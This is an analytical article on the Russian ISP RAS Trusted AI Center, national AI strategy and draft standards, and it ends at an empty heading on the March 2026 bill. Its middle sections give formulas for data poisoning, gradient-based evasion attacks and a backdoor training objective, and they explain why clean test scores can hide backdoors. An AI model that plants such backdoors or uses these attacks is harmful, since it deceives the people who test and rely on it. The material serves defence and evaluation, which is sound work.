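# The ISP RAS Trusted AI Center in Russia's national AI strategy and trusted-AI debate

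## The centre and the 2019 strategy that led to it

The Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence is a unit of the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), a state research institute in Moscow. It began work in 2021, after the institute won one of six federal grants for AI research. Its staff study how attackers can tamper with machine-learning models and the software around them, and build tools to find and block it. "Trusted AI" (*доверенный ИИ*) is the Russian official and technical term for AI that has passed security and quality checks, though the checks vary by document. Since 2021 the term has spread from research to the national AI strategy and then to a draft of Russia's 2026 AI law, though not to the law itself.

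### ISP RAS and secure software

Viktor Ivannikov, a member of the Academy, founded the institute on 25 January 1994 around his own school of research in system programming, the branch of computing that deals with operating systems, compilers and other software on which programs run. According to ISP RAS's *Technology Catalogue* (2024), the institute earns money from research contracts with companies and public bodies, applies the results at partner firms and trains students on the same projects. It also worked with foreign companies, opening a joint laboratory with Samsung in 2009, partly to make the Android and Tizen operating systems more secure, and joint laboratories with Huawei in 2019.

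The institute's best-known products serve secure software development, a set of required checks during the design, coding, testing and maintenance of a program. One of them, Svace, is a static analyser, which searches source code for likely errors without running it. Others do fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find ones that make it fail. By the institute's own count, more than 200 companies use these tools. Since 2019 ISP RAS has been the competence centre on secure development and code analysis for FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which sets information-security requirements for Russian state and critical systems. With FSTEC's support, it runs a second centre that looks for flaws in open-source system software. By 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel had accepted more than 420 of that centre's corrections.

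So when the institute began working on AI, it already had paying customers and a working relationship with the regulator, and it was used to treating trust in software as something engineers establish by inspection.

### What the 2019 strategy contains

President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 on 10 October 2019, by Decree 490. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) is an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the strategy's 59 paragraphs are about getting more research, data, processors, specialists and customers.

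The strategy's targets for 2024 included a significant rise in publications and citations, high-performance data centres, public datasets, and Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones. By 2030, Russian developers of AI software were to be among the world's leaders, specialised data centres were to run on Russian chips, and the shortage of AI specialists was to have ended. A flexible regulatory system was to guarantee public safety while encouraging development. The strategy left target values to a later government action plan, so the text alone provides little basis for measuring progress.

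Paragraph 19 sets out seven principles that bind everyone who carries out the strategy. The first protects rights and freedoms under Russian and international law, including the right to work and the chance to learn the skills needed in a digital economy. The security principle forbids using AI to harm people or organisations on purpose, and requires preventing and minimising the risk of other bad consequences. (The Russian word *безопасность* means both "security" and "safety". CSET's translator chose "security", although much of the content is closer to what English speakers call safety.) Transparency means that people can explain how an AI system works and reaches its results, and that users have non-discriminatory access to information about its algorithms. Technological sovereignty, meaning a preference for domestic technology, has the same rank as these principles. The other three concern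 links between research and industry, thrift, and competition.

None of the seven comes with a test or a threshold. A later paragraph is more definite, saying that the state may delegate some decisions to AI systems, but not decisions that could infringe citizens' rights. The strategy also warns that excessive regulation could slow the technology considerably.

President Putin's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) never uses the adjective *доверенный* ("trusted"). The related noun, *доверие* ("trust"), occurs once, in paragraph 8, which attributes low trust in AI partly to the fact that nobody understands how neural networks reach their results. Trust here is a public attitude, and the lack of it an obstacle to adoption; it is not yet a property that a system can have or lack. The strategy comes closest to the centre's later work in its plans for common standards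 of software security and fault tolerance, and for a way to certify AI products. The phrase "trusted AI" entered presidential policy only with the 2024 amendments.

### From the strategy to six research centres

In the same decree, Putin told the government to draw up and approve a federal project, "Artificial Intelligence", by 15 December 2019. The project was not approved until 2021, according to a copy of the *National strategy* page on Russia's national AI portal. The page lists the project's budget as 24.1 billion roubles of state money and 5.1 billion from other sources.

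Part of that money went to research centres. The Ministry of Economic Development ran the programme, and a working group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko picked six winners from 36 applicants. RUSSOFT's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* lists them as the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), ISP RAS, Innopolis University, ITMO University and the Higher School of Economics (HSE). Each could receive up to 1 billion roubles through 2024. Total funding, including outside contributions, was to reach 7 billion roubles, so partners had to supply at least 1 billion.

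ISP RAS won with a programme on trusted AI. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022) argued that a separate centre was needed because AI had created threats that existing tools for secure software development could not counter effectively. They added that government standards for AI were already appearing, but nobody could fully implement them without working tools.

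### Why the Academy took up AI security

The Academy's presidium, its standing governing body, established program analysis and cybersecurity as a research direction in 2018. In February 2021 the Ministry of Science and Higher Education made cybersecurity a speciality in which scholars can earn degrees in physics and mathematics. On 23 November 2021, about a month after the six centres won their grants, the presidium held a session on AI security. Arutyun Avetisyan, the director of ISP RAS, gave one of the two main reports. The other speakers included a manager from the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab and Alexander Shoitov, who was both a deputy minister for digital development and president of the Academy of Cryptography.

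Avetisyan argued that the trained model had become a new weak point. *Cybersecurity in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Avetisyan, 2022) explains that an attacker can hide several megabytes of malicious code among a neural network's numerical parameters without much loss of accuracy, and antivirus software will not detect it. Older problems also remain, since TensorFlow, a popular library for building such models, has about three million lines of code and depends on dozens of other libraries, any of which may contain ordinary bugs.

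The Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Information Security*, accepted this reasoning and noted that the worldwide search for answers had begun only three or four years earlier. It also warned that uncontrolled development of AI could threaten humanity, and linked this danger to the terms "friendly" and "trusted" AI, which it explained as AI that is well disposed toward people. The English word in brackets after *доверенный* is "trustworthy", the usual term in American and European policy documents for AI that deserves trust because it is reliable, secure, fair, transparent and accountable. The resolution, which dates from the centre's first year, therefore presents two ideas of trusted AI a page apart, one based on AI's goodwill toward people and the other on trustworthiness that an expert can assess.

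The presidium addressed the second idea in its instructions. It gave the Academy's council on AI methodology until 1 June 2022 to produce a method for assessing trust in AI, and it had officials draft a request to the national standards agency for a matching standard. Further draft requests were for at least five new laboratories in Academy institutes, at least three regional AI centres and a programme of at least ten small research projects a year. The centre at ISP RAS already had its grant, and the presidium treated it as one existing part of a field that needed many more. Avetisyan agreed, writing that a single programme was clearly not enough.

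### The centre's people and output

Avetisyan is the centre's most prominent spokesman, and Denis Turdakov, a computer scientist at ISP RAS, is the lead author of its 2022 account of its work. The centre is better understood as a network than as a laboratory with a fixed staff. The 2022 account has 20 authors, who list eight institutions between them, and Turdakov alone lists three.

Academic partners include MIPT, Skoltech, Innopolis University, Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod and two units of Moscow State University, one of them medical. Kaspersky Lab, EC-Leasing, Interprocom and TechnoProm joined from industry. These companies prepare and provide datasets, test the centre's software and try it in their own operations. In 2022 Avetisyan also mentioned joint work with the Academy of Cryptography and a long-term contract with Samsung Electronics on making machine-learning models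 easier to interpret.

Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*, an index entry kept by the Steklov Mathematical Institute, listed 162 people, 293 authors and 548 publications in December 2025. The centre is large, but these numbers are a poor guide to how much research it does on AI security. In 2022, Turdakov and colleagues reported work ranging from defences against attacks to general optimisation theory and a method for cutting human figures out of video. By then the centre had nine papers at top-ranked ("A\*") conferences and seven articles in journals from the top quarter of their field.

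The main practical result reported for that year was a pair of hardened versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine-learning libraries. Industrial partners had already begun to try them out. By 2024 they were called TrustFlow and TrustTorch, and the centre had released a stable version of a cloud platform that combines them with its tools for testing models and data. According to ISP RAS, TrustTorch passed state trials and was recommended for supply to the Russian armed forces and for serial production. Kaspersky Lab and EC-Leasing also use the centre's technology. Since 2023 the institute has run a yearly training programme on trusted AI at Sirius University.

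### Later rounds of money

d-economy.ru's *Concept for Selecting AI Research Centres Presented* (2023) reports that officials planned to use the second round of grants for six new centres, each serving one branch of the economy, such as health care, transport or construction. The planners thought the first six centres had focused too narrowly on fundamental research. That criticism applies less to ISP RAS than it might to others, since its partners were by then trying out finished software.

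The centre almost certainly received no money from the second round. The plan barred first-round winners from competing, and a later official count fits that rule. In November 2025 Chernyshenko said 13 teams had been selected so far, according to TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*. Seven of them won in the third round, and the other six match the number of places in the second. The total would have been lower if ISP RAS or any other third-round winner had also won in the second. The exclusion probably did the centre little harm, because its first grant ran through 2024.

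It returned in the third round, in June 2025. HSE's *AI Research Centre* page lists seven winners, the original six and Moscow State University. Each winner gets about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, 676 million in all, and industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget every year (Skoltech, 2025). ITMO reports 19 applications and a total of 4.7 billion roubles for the seven winners. In nominal terms, the new grant is worth slightly more per year than the first one was at its maximum.

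The competition's focus had shifted, though, to large foundation models, systems in which several AI agents cooperate, and elements of "strong" AI, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Trustworthiness was still one theme among several. The centre, which made its name by securing image classifiers and software libraries, now gets its money from a programme about much more general systems.

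### The Consortium

ISP RAS also works through a wider body, the Consortium for research on the security of AI technologies, which brings together ministries, security companies, banks and universities. The most detailed information about it comes from presentations its organisers gave in 2025. Vartan Padaryan, who heads a laboratory at ISP RAS, chairs its fourth working group, on secure AI development. *Secure Development of AI Technologies* (Padaryan, 2025) lists 23 member organisations for that group alone, including the Ministry of Digital Development, the Academy of Cryptography, the bank VTB, HSE and many of Russia's larger security firms, such as Positive Technologies, InfoTeCS and Solar.

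Each working group handles a different stage between writing a rule and approving a product. The first handles lists of threats and proposals for regulation. Padaryan's group decides what developers should do at each stage of building a model and which tools they should use. The second group tests the result. Its leader, Pyotr Ganelin, works for a non-profit centre for digital cryptography. In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, he lists datasets, trained models and the supporting software as the things to test. The third group designs a register of trusted AI solutions, which products would enter after passing those tests. ISP RAS also belongs to the second and third groups.

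Padaryan believes that laws and regulations alone cannot make AI trustworthy and that developers need tools. His group planned to collect good practice by April 2025, try out an automated chain of security checks at ISP RAS in August, draft guidance in November and install the chain on the second group's test benches in December. For many of the checks, his slides list free foreign software as a stopgap, to be replaced step by step with "trusted" versions, as ISP RAS had already done with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

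*Security of Artificial Intelligence* (Shoitov, 2025) presented pilot projects in which regional governments submit AI systems they already have for examination. Novosibirsk region offered a voice self-service system, Sakhalin a system that analyses video, and Tatarstan both a tool that recognises farmland in photographs and a generative model. The pilots were intended partly to produce draft documents for moving state and municipal systems to trusted AI.

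That would make the register important, since a place on it could determine what public bodies may use. In mid-2025 it was still a draft. *Register of Trusted AI Technologies* (Vitkova, 2025) scheduled only the design work for completion by the end of that year.

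## What the centre means by trusted AI and how it tests for it

ISP RAS draws mostly on computer security to decide which systems qualify for a register of trusted AI. It counts a system as trusted when engineers have checked it against known attacks and can show the results.

### What the Russian words mean

*Доверенный* ("trusted") comes from the verb "to entrust". In everyday Russian, a *доверенное лицо* is a person authorised to act for someone else, and a *доверенность* is a power of attorney. The adjective suggests that somebody has vouched for the thing, whereas a thing can be "trustworthy" even if nobody has checked it. ISP RAS also uses *доверенность* to mean the property of being trusted, which translates awkwardly as "trustedness".

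Avetisyan has defined this property in several ways. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Avetisyan, 2024), an article for the Academy's journal, he wrote that people use "trusted" for protected and secure AI technologies, and that trustedness in software "includes" security. He went further on 30 January 2025, when an early slide in *System Programming and Technologies for Creating Trusted Systems* (Avetisyan, 2025) put an equals sign between trustedness "in this context" and *безопасность*. As in the 2019 strategy, the word could mean either "safety" or "security". "Security" is the better translation here because the slide is about software in general, and a later one with the same pairing in its title lists standards for secure software.

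Less than two weeks later, on 11 February, Avetisyan told another audience that cybersecurity is only part of trustedness in AI. The January presentation contains the same slide, and he had shown an English version in October 2024, so the view was not new. He equates trust with security for ordinary programs, but for AI he adds a "socio-humanitarian" side, which includes dishonest output from generative models and the manipulation of public opinion or of vulnerable people. The slide also quotes the 2024 strategy's definition, which is broader still.

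According to the slide's heading, trusting AI is not enough, because people need to know why they trust it. The previous slide reports a December 2024 poll in which 52% of Russians trusted AI and 38% did not. Avetisyan comments that many of the doubters' fears are justified. The 2019 strategy had treated low trust as an obstacle to adoption, but Avetisyan also sees trust without good grounds as a problem.

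Most of the centre's tools address security. The centre also has a tool for detecting bias and helped build SLAVA, a set of test questions on Russian history and politics. Avetisyan argues that the security tools also help against social harms, but he wants psychologists, philosophers and sociologists to join the work. This suggests that he does not think engineers can test for everything he includes in trust.

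Turdakov and colleagues added in 2022 that trust must be judged together with performance. It is easy to build a model that resists attack if it need not be accurate or fast. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture, for example, cannot be fooled into changing its answer, but it is useless. A trusted system, in the sense the centre can test, is therefore one that resists a stated set of attacks while still doing its job well enough.

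### Attacks from data to deployment

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Avetisyan, October 2024), a set of English-language conference slides, sorts the threats by stage: preparing the data, training the model and running it. Attackers can also target the surrounding code and its suppliers at any stage.

The main danger at the data stage is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker does not always need to falsify labels. In one method that Avetisyan describes, the attacker wants the model to mistake a particular dog for a fish, and makes a poisoned picture *x* by minimising

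‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here *t* is the picture of the dog, *b* is an ordinary picture of a fish, and *f* is the network's internal description of a picture. The first term brings the network's description of *x* close to its description of the dog. The second, weighted by β, keeps *x* looking like the fish. A person checking the dataset sees a correctly labelled fish, but the network learns to classify that dog as a fish.

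During training, an attacker may steal the data or tamper with the code. Many developers also start from a downloaded model that someone else trained, which may contain malware or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Once the model is running, the best-known threat is the evasion attack, a small change to an input that causes a wrong answer. The simplest version fits on one line:

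x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

*J* measures the error of a model with parameters θ on picture *x*, whose correct label is *y*. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each pixel to increase the error, and ε sets the size of the change. In the standard example, which Avetisyan reproduces, a model is 57.7% confident that a picture shows a panda. After a change with ε at 0.007, too small for a person to notice, the model is 99.3% confident that the picture shows a gibbon. Attackers can also copy a model by querying it many times, extract private training data from it, or write prompts that get a generative model to give out dangerous information.

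An attack that uses the formula requires full access to the model, so security researchers call it a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Avetisyan warns that keeping a model secret does not make it safe, because altered inputs that fool one model may also fool another.

Turdakov and colleagues report that the centre's white-box attacks succeeded against its partners' models for marking out regions in X-ray images and for estimating a person's age from gene activity. It is less clear how often such attacks would succeed outside a laboratory. In 2022 Avetisyan conceded that the most-studied type of attacker is rarely effective in practice. He added that researchers had concentrated on classifying images, while real products more often depend on other tasks, such as locating objects, for which defences were less developed.

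One defence is to train the model on attacked examples. The centre says it has used further training to protect a vision system that recognises a person even in a T-shirt printed with a pattern designed to confuse it. Another defence is to calculate a guarantee. Skoltech researchers working with the centre estimated the probability that a model fails when the attack is drawn at random from a known distribution. They used Chernoff–Cramér bounds, which limit how often a random quantity can stray far from its average. The result is mathematically valid, but a determined attacker will look for the worst case rather than choose an attack at random.

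### Why a good test score can hide a backdoor

Backdoors show most clearly why ordinary testing is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model to read road signs from 50,000 photographs. An attacker who supplied some of them has added a small yellow square to 500 photographs of stop signs, 1% of the total, and labelled them "speed limit". The model learns to read normal signs from the other 49,500 photographs, but it also learns from the altered 500 that a yellow square means "speed limit".

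The company then tests the model on 10,000 new photographs. The model gets 96% right, as a clean model would. None of the test photographs has a yellow square, so the test never triggers the hidden rule. Even if five of them had one by chance, the score would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. Later somebody puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, and the model misreads it 98 times out of 100.

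An attacker who controls the training can aim for this result directly, by choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average of

(1 − λ) · L(F(x; θ), y) + λ · L(F(x + t; θ), y_T)

*F* is the model and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term rewards correct answers *y* on clean inputs. The second rewards the attacker's chosen answer *y_T* whenever the trigger *t* is present, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the attacker also wants high accuracy on clean data, that accuracy does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

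A defender cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. Even if the defender knew that the trigger was a black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, there would be 65,536 possible patches and 841 positions for each, or about 55 million combinations. A real defender knows neither the trigger's size nor its colour.

Researchers therefore look for traces of the backdoor. One published method removes neurons that rarely activate, on the assumption that they probably encode the trigger. Another uses explanation techniques to find the suspicious part of an image, cuts it out and fills the gap with a generative model. Both suit triggers that occupy a definite place, but the centre's researchers have devised a backdoor attack on text classifiers in which the trigger is a change in word order, so there is no separate part to cut out. In January 2025, the centre was still researching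 defences against invisible poisoning of images.

### The argument for tools

The centre uses these threats to justify its existence, though some steps in the argument are stronger than others. Avetisyan argues that the weak points of an AI system lie mainly in its data and parameters, where ordinary code analysis cannot find them. By this reasoning, enforcing rules for trusted AI requires new testing tools, and a country that wants its own rules needs its own tools.

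Avetisyan gives no count to show that data and parameters are the main weak points, though they do create new ones. The centre has also found many ordinary bugs. In their 2022 work on TensorFlow and PyTorch, its staff concentrated on the component that loads trained models, because such models often come from untrusted sources. Fuzzing exposed seven errors in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow, and Svace found 13 more in PyTorch and eight more in TensorFlow. The centre collected the fixes in what became TrustTorch and TrustFlow, and by January 2025 the original projects had accepted more than 80 of its corrections. Attackers can also build backdoors into the structure of a network rather than its data or parameters, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys these.

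The claim about code analysis is the strongest step in the argument, because a static analyser reads instructions, while a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. But the failure of existing tools does not prove that new ones will work.

The claim about enforcement is right for rules on technical properties. Inspectors can't enforce a law that requires robustness if nobody can measure it. In their presentation of 13 May, *Developing Secure Software That Implements AI Technologies*, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) say that people already ignore proposals for AI regulation that lack clear criteria and means of checking. Other rules concern how people use a system, and inspectors don't need special tools to enforce them. They can enforce the ban on social scoring in the European Union's AI Act by finding out what a system is for. Avetisyan's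 own rule, that AI must not make the final decision where life or health is at stake, is also about use.

The weakest part of the argument is that the tools must be domestic, since being Russian does not make a test more accurate. Avetisyan says in his slides that a country can create its own rules only with its own technology, but he also praises COMPL-AI, a program that checks language models against the EU's AI Act. Swiss and Bulgarian organisations built COMPL-AI, and Switzerland is not in the EU. TrustFlow and TrustTorch are also repaired versions of American software.

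A better argument for domestic tools is that users need to be able to inspect, repair and maintain them without depending on a foreign supplier. Avetisyan seems to mean something similar, since he wants full control of the code but insists that nobody can develop modern software alone. Still, the emphasis on domestic technology continues. *ISP RAS Conference to Present a Domestic Pipeline for Secure Software Development* (CNews, 2026) previewed the institute's annual meeting on 9–11 December 2026.

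### The platform and its roadmap

The centre's Trusted AI Platform is a cloud platform for AI developers. Under the original plan, from 2022, it would store and analyse trusted datasets and models, and provide the usual checks for secure software. Developers can run it on a public or private cloud, and the centre designed it so that engineers could add new attacks and defences as they appeared. The centre also has to keep checking TrustFlow and TrustTorch as the original libraries change.

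Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov's presentation includes a roadmap that marks finished work with ticks.

| Planned for | Tests and defences | Tasks supported | Status on 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | General architecture; test for evasion | Classifying images, tables and time series; predicting numbers from tables | Done |
| Q4 2025 | Tests for privacy attacks and poisoning | Dividing images into regions; detecting objects in images | Done |
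| Q1 2026 | Defences against evasion | Classifying video | Done |
| Q2 2026 | Defences against privacy attacks and poisoning | Classifying text | Not yet done |
| Q3 2026 | Test with inputs unlike the training data | Forecasting time series | Not yet done |

In May 2026 the platform could therefore test a model for poisoning, but defences against poisoning were planned and not yet available. The platform also lacked support for text classification, a much simpler task than the open-ended writing that language models do. Avetisyan had listed separate tools for attacking and defending text classifiers in 2025, so the gap is partly that existing tools had not been added to the platform. He had also listed a tool for finding backdoors in trained models, which the roadmap does not mention by name.

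The May presentation lists a tool that controls the output of large language models and a separate system for testing them, called GRACE-LLM. ISP RAS built GRACE-LLM with RANEPA, the Russian presidential academy of public administration. The system generates test questions, rephrases them in more than ten ways without changing their meaning, and can test over 50 models with more than 30 measures. The rephrasing helps find models whose answers depend on the wording of a question. But the system tests answers to known questions, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor could still pass.

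Defences can also interfere with one another or with other goals, so a developer who improves one item on a checklist of trust may make another worse. The centre has studied this in graph neural networks, which learn from connections between items, such as friendships in a social network. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that combines methods for explaining these networks with methods for defending them, because existing tools rarely did both. A companion paper, *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025), compares how defences against poisoning and evasion affect people's ability to explain a model's decisions across six network designs.

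### The draft standard

ISP RAS has also drafted a national standard on the secure development of software that implements AI, working through Technical Committee 362, the standards committee on information protection under FSTEC. The draft builds on GOST R 56939-2024, the general Russian standard for secure software development, and covers both predictive and generative AI.

The draft regulates how developers build the software and leaves the other stages of an AI system's life cycle to other documents. It covers the model's parameters and the programs that run the model, restrict its behaviour or extend its abilities, and this last group includes AI agents. Lobanov (2026), in *A Mandate Instead of a Password*, noted in September that the new AI law gives companies almost no guidance on agents, and that requirements for agents are taking shape in standards. Training software counts as part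 of the product if users will train the model themselves. Otherwise it does not, but developers must still meet the draft's requirements for the training process and its tools. The general standard still applies to a program that merely uses AI, but developers must account for AI threats when designing and testing it.

Most of the draft adapts existing processes. Developers must, for example, set separate security requirements for the model, monitor it in use and simulate attacks on it. Two processes are new:

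- Dataset management (process 5.26) is meant to ensure the quality of training data and prevent manipulation. Developers must protect the place where they store the data, analyse it with suitable tools, have annotators cross-check labels and write rules for handling it.
- Secure training (process 5.27) is meant to keep errors and weaknesses in the training environment from getting into the model. Developers must protect that environment, apply suitable defences, measure the quality of training and use trusted machine-learning frameworks.

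Cross-checking labels should catch the false stop signs in the earlier example but would not catch the poisoned fish, because its label is correct. The draft's requirement for analysis with tools therefore matters more.

ISP RAS wrote the requirement for trusted frameworks, and the same presentation offers the institute's own TrustFlow and TrustTorch as a way to meet it. This is a conflict of interest, though it also follows from the institute's belief that rules should require only what existing technology can deliver. Other organisations on the committee could ask whether a competitor's framework would qualify, and on what evidence.

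One software developer has tried out the draft. In May 2026, Padaryan and his colleagues hoped it would be adopted by the end of the year, but called that plan optimistic. It was still a draft as of their latest account.

### How much a test can prove

Dmitry Namiot and Eugene Ilyushin, who also study attacks on machine learning, doubt that anyone can test AI conclusively for trust. In *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems*, they define trust as a guarantee of a system's results. It would have to cover the model's stability, its performance on new data, the absence of backdoors and much else. They argue that for almost all of these, no assessment method gives a final answer.

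This is a serious objection to the centre's programme. A robustness test shows that a model withstood the attacks the testers tried, but not that it will withstand new ones. The backdoor example shows how little a clean result may mean.

Namiot and Ilyushin suggest that if auditors cannot measure whether a defence worked, they can at least record whether the developer tried one. Auditors could give points for each attempt and compare products by their scores, and developers could see what they had missed. The two propose basing such audits on a Russian adaptation of a European questionnaire on trustworthy AI.

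An audit of this kind is practical, and ordinary software security already works similarly. No analyser proves that a large program has no bugs. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years and left about half a million websites vulnerable. Secure development standards require careful work because nobody can certify perfection. However, awarding points for effort can reward a developer who uses many poor defences over one who uses a few good ones. The draft standard is stronger here because it combines required processes with tests of the data and the model, but a product could still earn the label "trusted" without proof that it has no flaws.

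Businesses appear to want tests as well as paperwork. In November 2026, IT companies proposed independent sites for testing AI. *Доверяй, но взламывай* ("Trust, but Hack") (Antipov, 2026) reports that the tests would include checking whether a system can undo its own actions. *Business Proposes Testing Trust in Neural Networks at Independent AI Sites* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that the owner of an information system with AI would still be liable for its failures after a successful check.

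## Trusted AI in the 2024 strategy, the ethics code and the 2026 AI law

On 15 February 2024, President Putin amended the national AI strategy by Decree 124 and gave trusted AI an official definition. Trusted AI technologies must meet security standards, and their developers must have considered the principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. It must also be impossible for the use of the technologies to harm people, violate their basic rights and freedoms, or damage the interests of society and the state.

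### What the centre's tools could show

In *Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Ensuring National Security* (2025), Zharova, a legal scholar at the Academy's Institute of State and Law, searched Russian laws, technical standards and the AI industry's ethics code for the meaning of these terms.

The centre can help most with the security standards, since most of its tools address security. But the definition names no standards. Zharova counted 61 Russian standards on AI at the end of February 2025. The one closest to the centre's work, on secure development of AI software, is still a draft. Until it takes effect, engineers can report test results but cannot certify that a product complies with it.

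Zharova found a usable meaning for objectivity in GOST R 59276-2020, a standard on trust in AI. The standard treats objectivity as impartiality, so a system's assessments should not have an unjustified bias. The centre has tools that explain a model's decisions, detect bias and detect when incoming data drift from the training data. Avetisyan gives the example of an Amazon recruiting model that preferred men because most of the CVs in its training data came from men. A bias test would reveal that preference.

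It would not settle whether a difference is unjustified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and a model picks exactly those 75 people. Comparing the success rates of all applicants shows a bias, since 50% of the men and 25% of the women succeed, but comparing only qualified applicants shows none, because the model picked them all. The strategy does not specify which measure to use.

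On non-discrimination, Zharova cites the ethics code, which requires companies to make sure that their algorithms and datasets do not cause intentional discrimination. Under the code, openly stated rules that treat groups of users differently do not count as discrimination. The centre's bias tool measures outcomes and cannot establish intent, so it could flag a system that the code permits. Zharova also expects the state to put national security first whenever it conflicts with equal treatment.

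The centre has no tool for ethics, and it is hard to see how it could build one. Zharova found no definition of the ethics principle in Russian law, or even in the ethics code, and she objects to making trusted AI depend on the principle until someone defines it. She suggests using the code's principle of socially responsible behaviour, but that principle describes how people behave, and testing a model provides little evidence of that.

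The same difficulty affects all three principles, because the definition's criterion is whether developers took account of them. Records of how a team chose its data and handled complaints may be better evidence than any test of the finished product.

### Why nobody can verify that harm is excluded

The 2019 strategy called for preventing and minimising the risk of bad consequences. A developer can provide evidence of that by showing that a risk has fallen. Excluding the possibility of harm requires showing that the risk is zero, which no amount of testing can do.

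Suppose a model has an unknown probability *p* of giving a harmful answer, and testers ask it *n* independent questions without getting one. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or roughly p > 3/n

After 10,000 clean answers, testers can say that the model gives harmful answers less than about 0.03% of the time. If the model answers a million questions a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful answers. More tests lower the limit but never bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but an attacker will deliberately ask different ones.

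Mathematical proof can go further than testing, but only for a precisely stated property, such as that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. Harm cannot be stated this precisely because it depends on what happens around the model. Avetisyan describes an accident in California in October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then drove another six metres with the person trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software. No attacker was involved, and testers could have checked for this sequence of events only if they had anticipated it. A model that works perfectly can also cause harm. For example, a stalker can use the same accurate face recognition as a bank.

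Taken literally, the definition excludes every AI technology. It makes more sense as an aim, but officials must then decide how much risk is acceptable, because the definition sets no level.

The "interests of the state" are a further problem, because officials both define these interests and judge whether a system has damaged them. The wording allows a narrow or a broad reading. On the narrow reading, it protects things like state secrets, government databases and power stations, and the centre's security tests are directly relevant. On the broad reading, officials could also treat a chatbot's accurate answer to a question that embarrasses the government as damage. The state's interests would then conflict with the principle of objectivity, and a technical test could not decide which should prevail.

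### What else the amendments require

The amended strategy also contains more practical instructions. According to *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), the strategy gained ten new definitions and a section on introducing trusted AI, and the number of areas for regulation rose from 9 to 28. All three authors work for Sberbank, one of Russia's largest AI developers.

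According to Zharova, the strategy calls for a list of areas in which AI could damage Russia's security. In those areas, developers must follow information-security requirements for trusted AI. The strategy also calls for a way to assess ethical risks and a system for checking whether AI complies with Russian law.

Zharova concludes that trusted AI is becoming mandatory wherever national security is at risk. If so, the requirement in practice is much narrower than the definition of trusted AI. Developers in the most sensitive areas must meet information-security requirements, which are the part of trust that the centre knows how to test.

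### The AI Alliance's ethics code

The ethics code, which dates from 26 October 2021, is older than the definition. The AI Alliance Russia, an association of companies that develop and use AI, wrote it with support from academics, the government's Analytical Centre and the Ministry of Economic Development, which also ran the grant programme for the research centres. Avetisyan says about 500 experts took part.

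HSE University's *Ethics and Trusted AI* describes the code as human-centred and risk-oriented. A risk-oriented approach matches precautions to the harm a system could do. In Avetisyan's summary, the code prioritises human rights, holds people responsible for what AI does, and calls for secure data and safe technologies.

The code is not legally binding, but organisations that choose to join commit themselves to its principles. In *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Pashchenko (2026), a lawyer at Kuban State University, sees the code as a partial success for industry self-regulation. The Alliance later published *The White Paper of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses 42 ethical issues, and in July 2025 the Bank of Russia sent financial firms a separate code.

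It is hard to tell from public records whether signatories keep their promises. The Alliance's October 2025 list of signatories gives only names, with no information on audits, complaints or breaches. ISP RAS is on the list, along with the other five winners of the first research-centre grants. The numbering stops at 453, although Avetisyan had counted 850 signatories in February 2025, including 42 foreign ones from 24 countries. At least one organisation, Rosatom's Technical Academy, appears twice.

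Avetisyan writes approvingly of the code but does not treat it as proof that anyone's AI is secure. In his 2024 article, he says that generally accepted methods and tools for developing secure AI do not yet exist.

He is right to distinguish the two. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model from a company that has signed the code. The company has publicly promised to behave responsibly with this product and later ones, but its signature does not show that the model can resist an altered X-ray. A robustness test could provide some evidence of that, though only for one version of the model. The test would not show whether the company will misuse patients' data, which the promise does cover.

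Certification could provide evidence to support promises about AI. Russia had no mandatory AI certification when Neznamov and colleagues wrote in 2025, but the federal standards agency had registered a voluntary scheme called Intellimetrics. It tests AI systems against national standards to establish whether they work as advertised in a particular setting. Neznamov and colleagues expect the scheme to "guarantee" that they do, which is too strong for the reasons above, but the claim is specific enough to test.

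### The March 2026 bill
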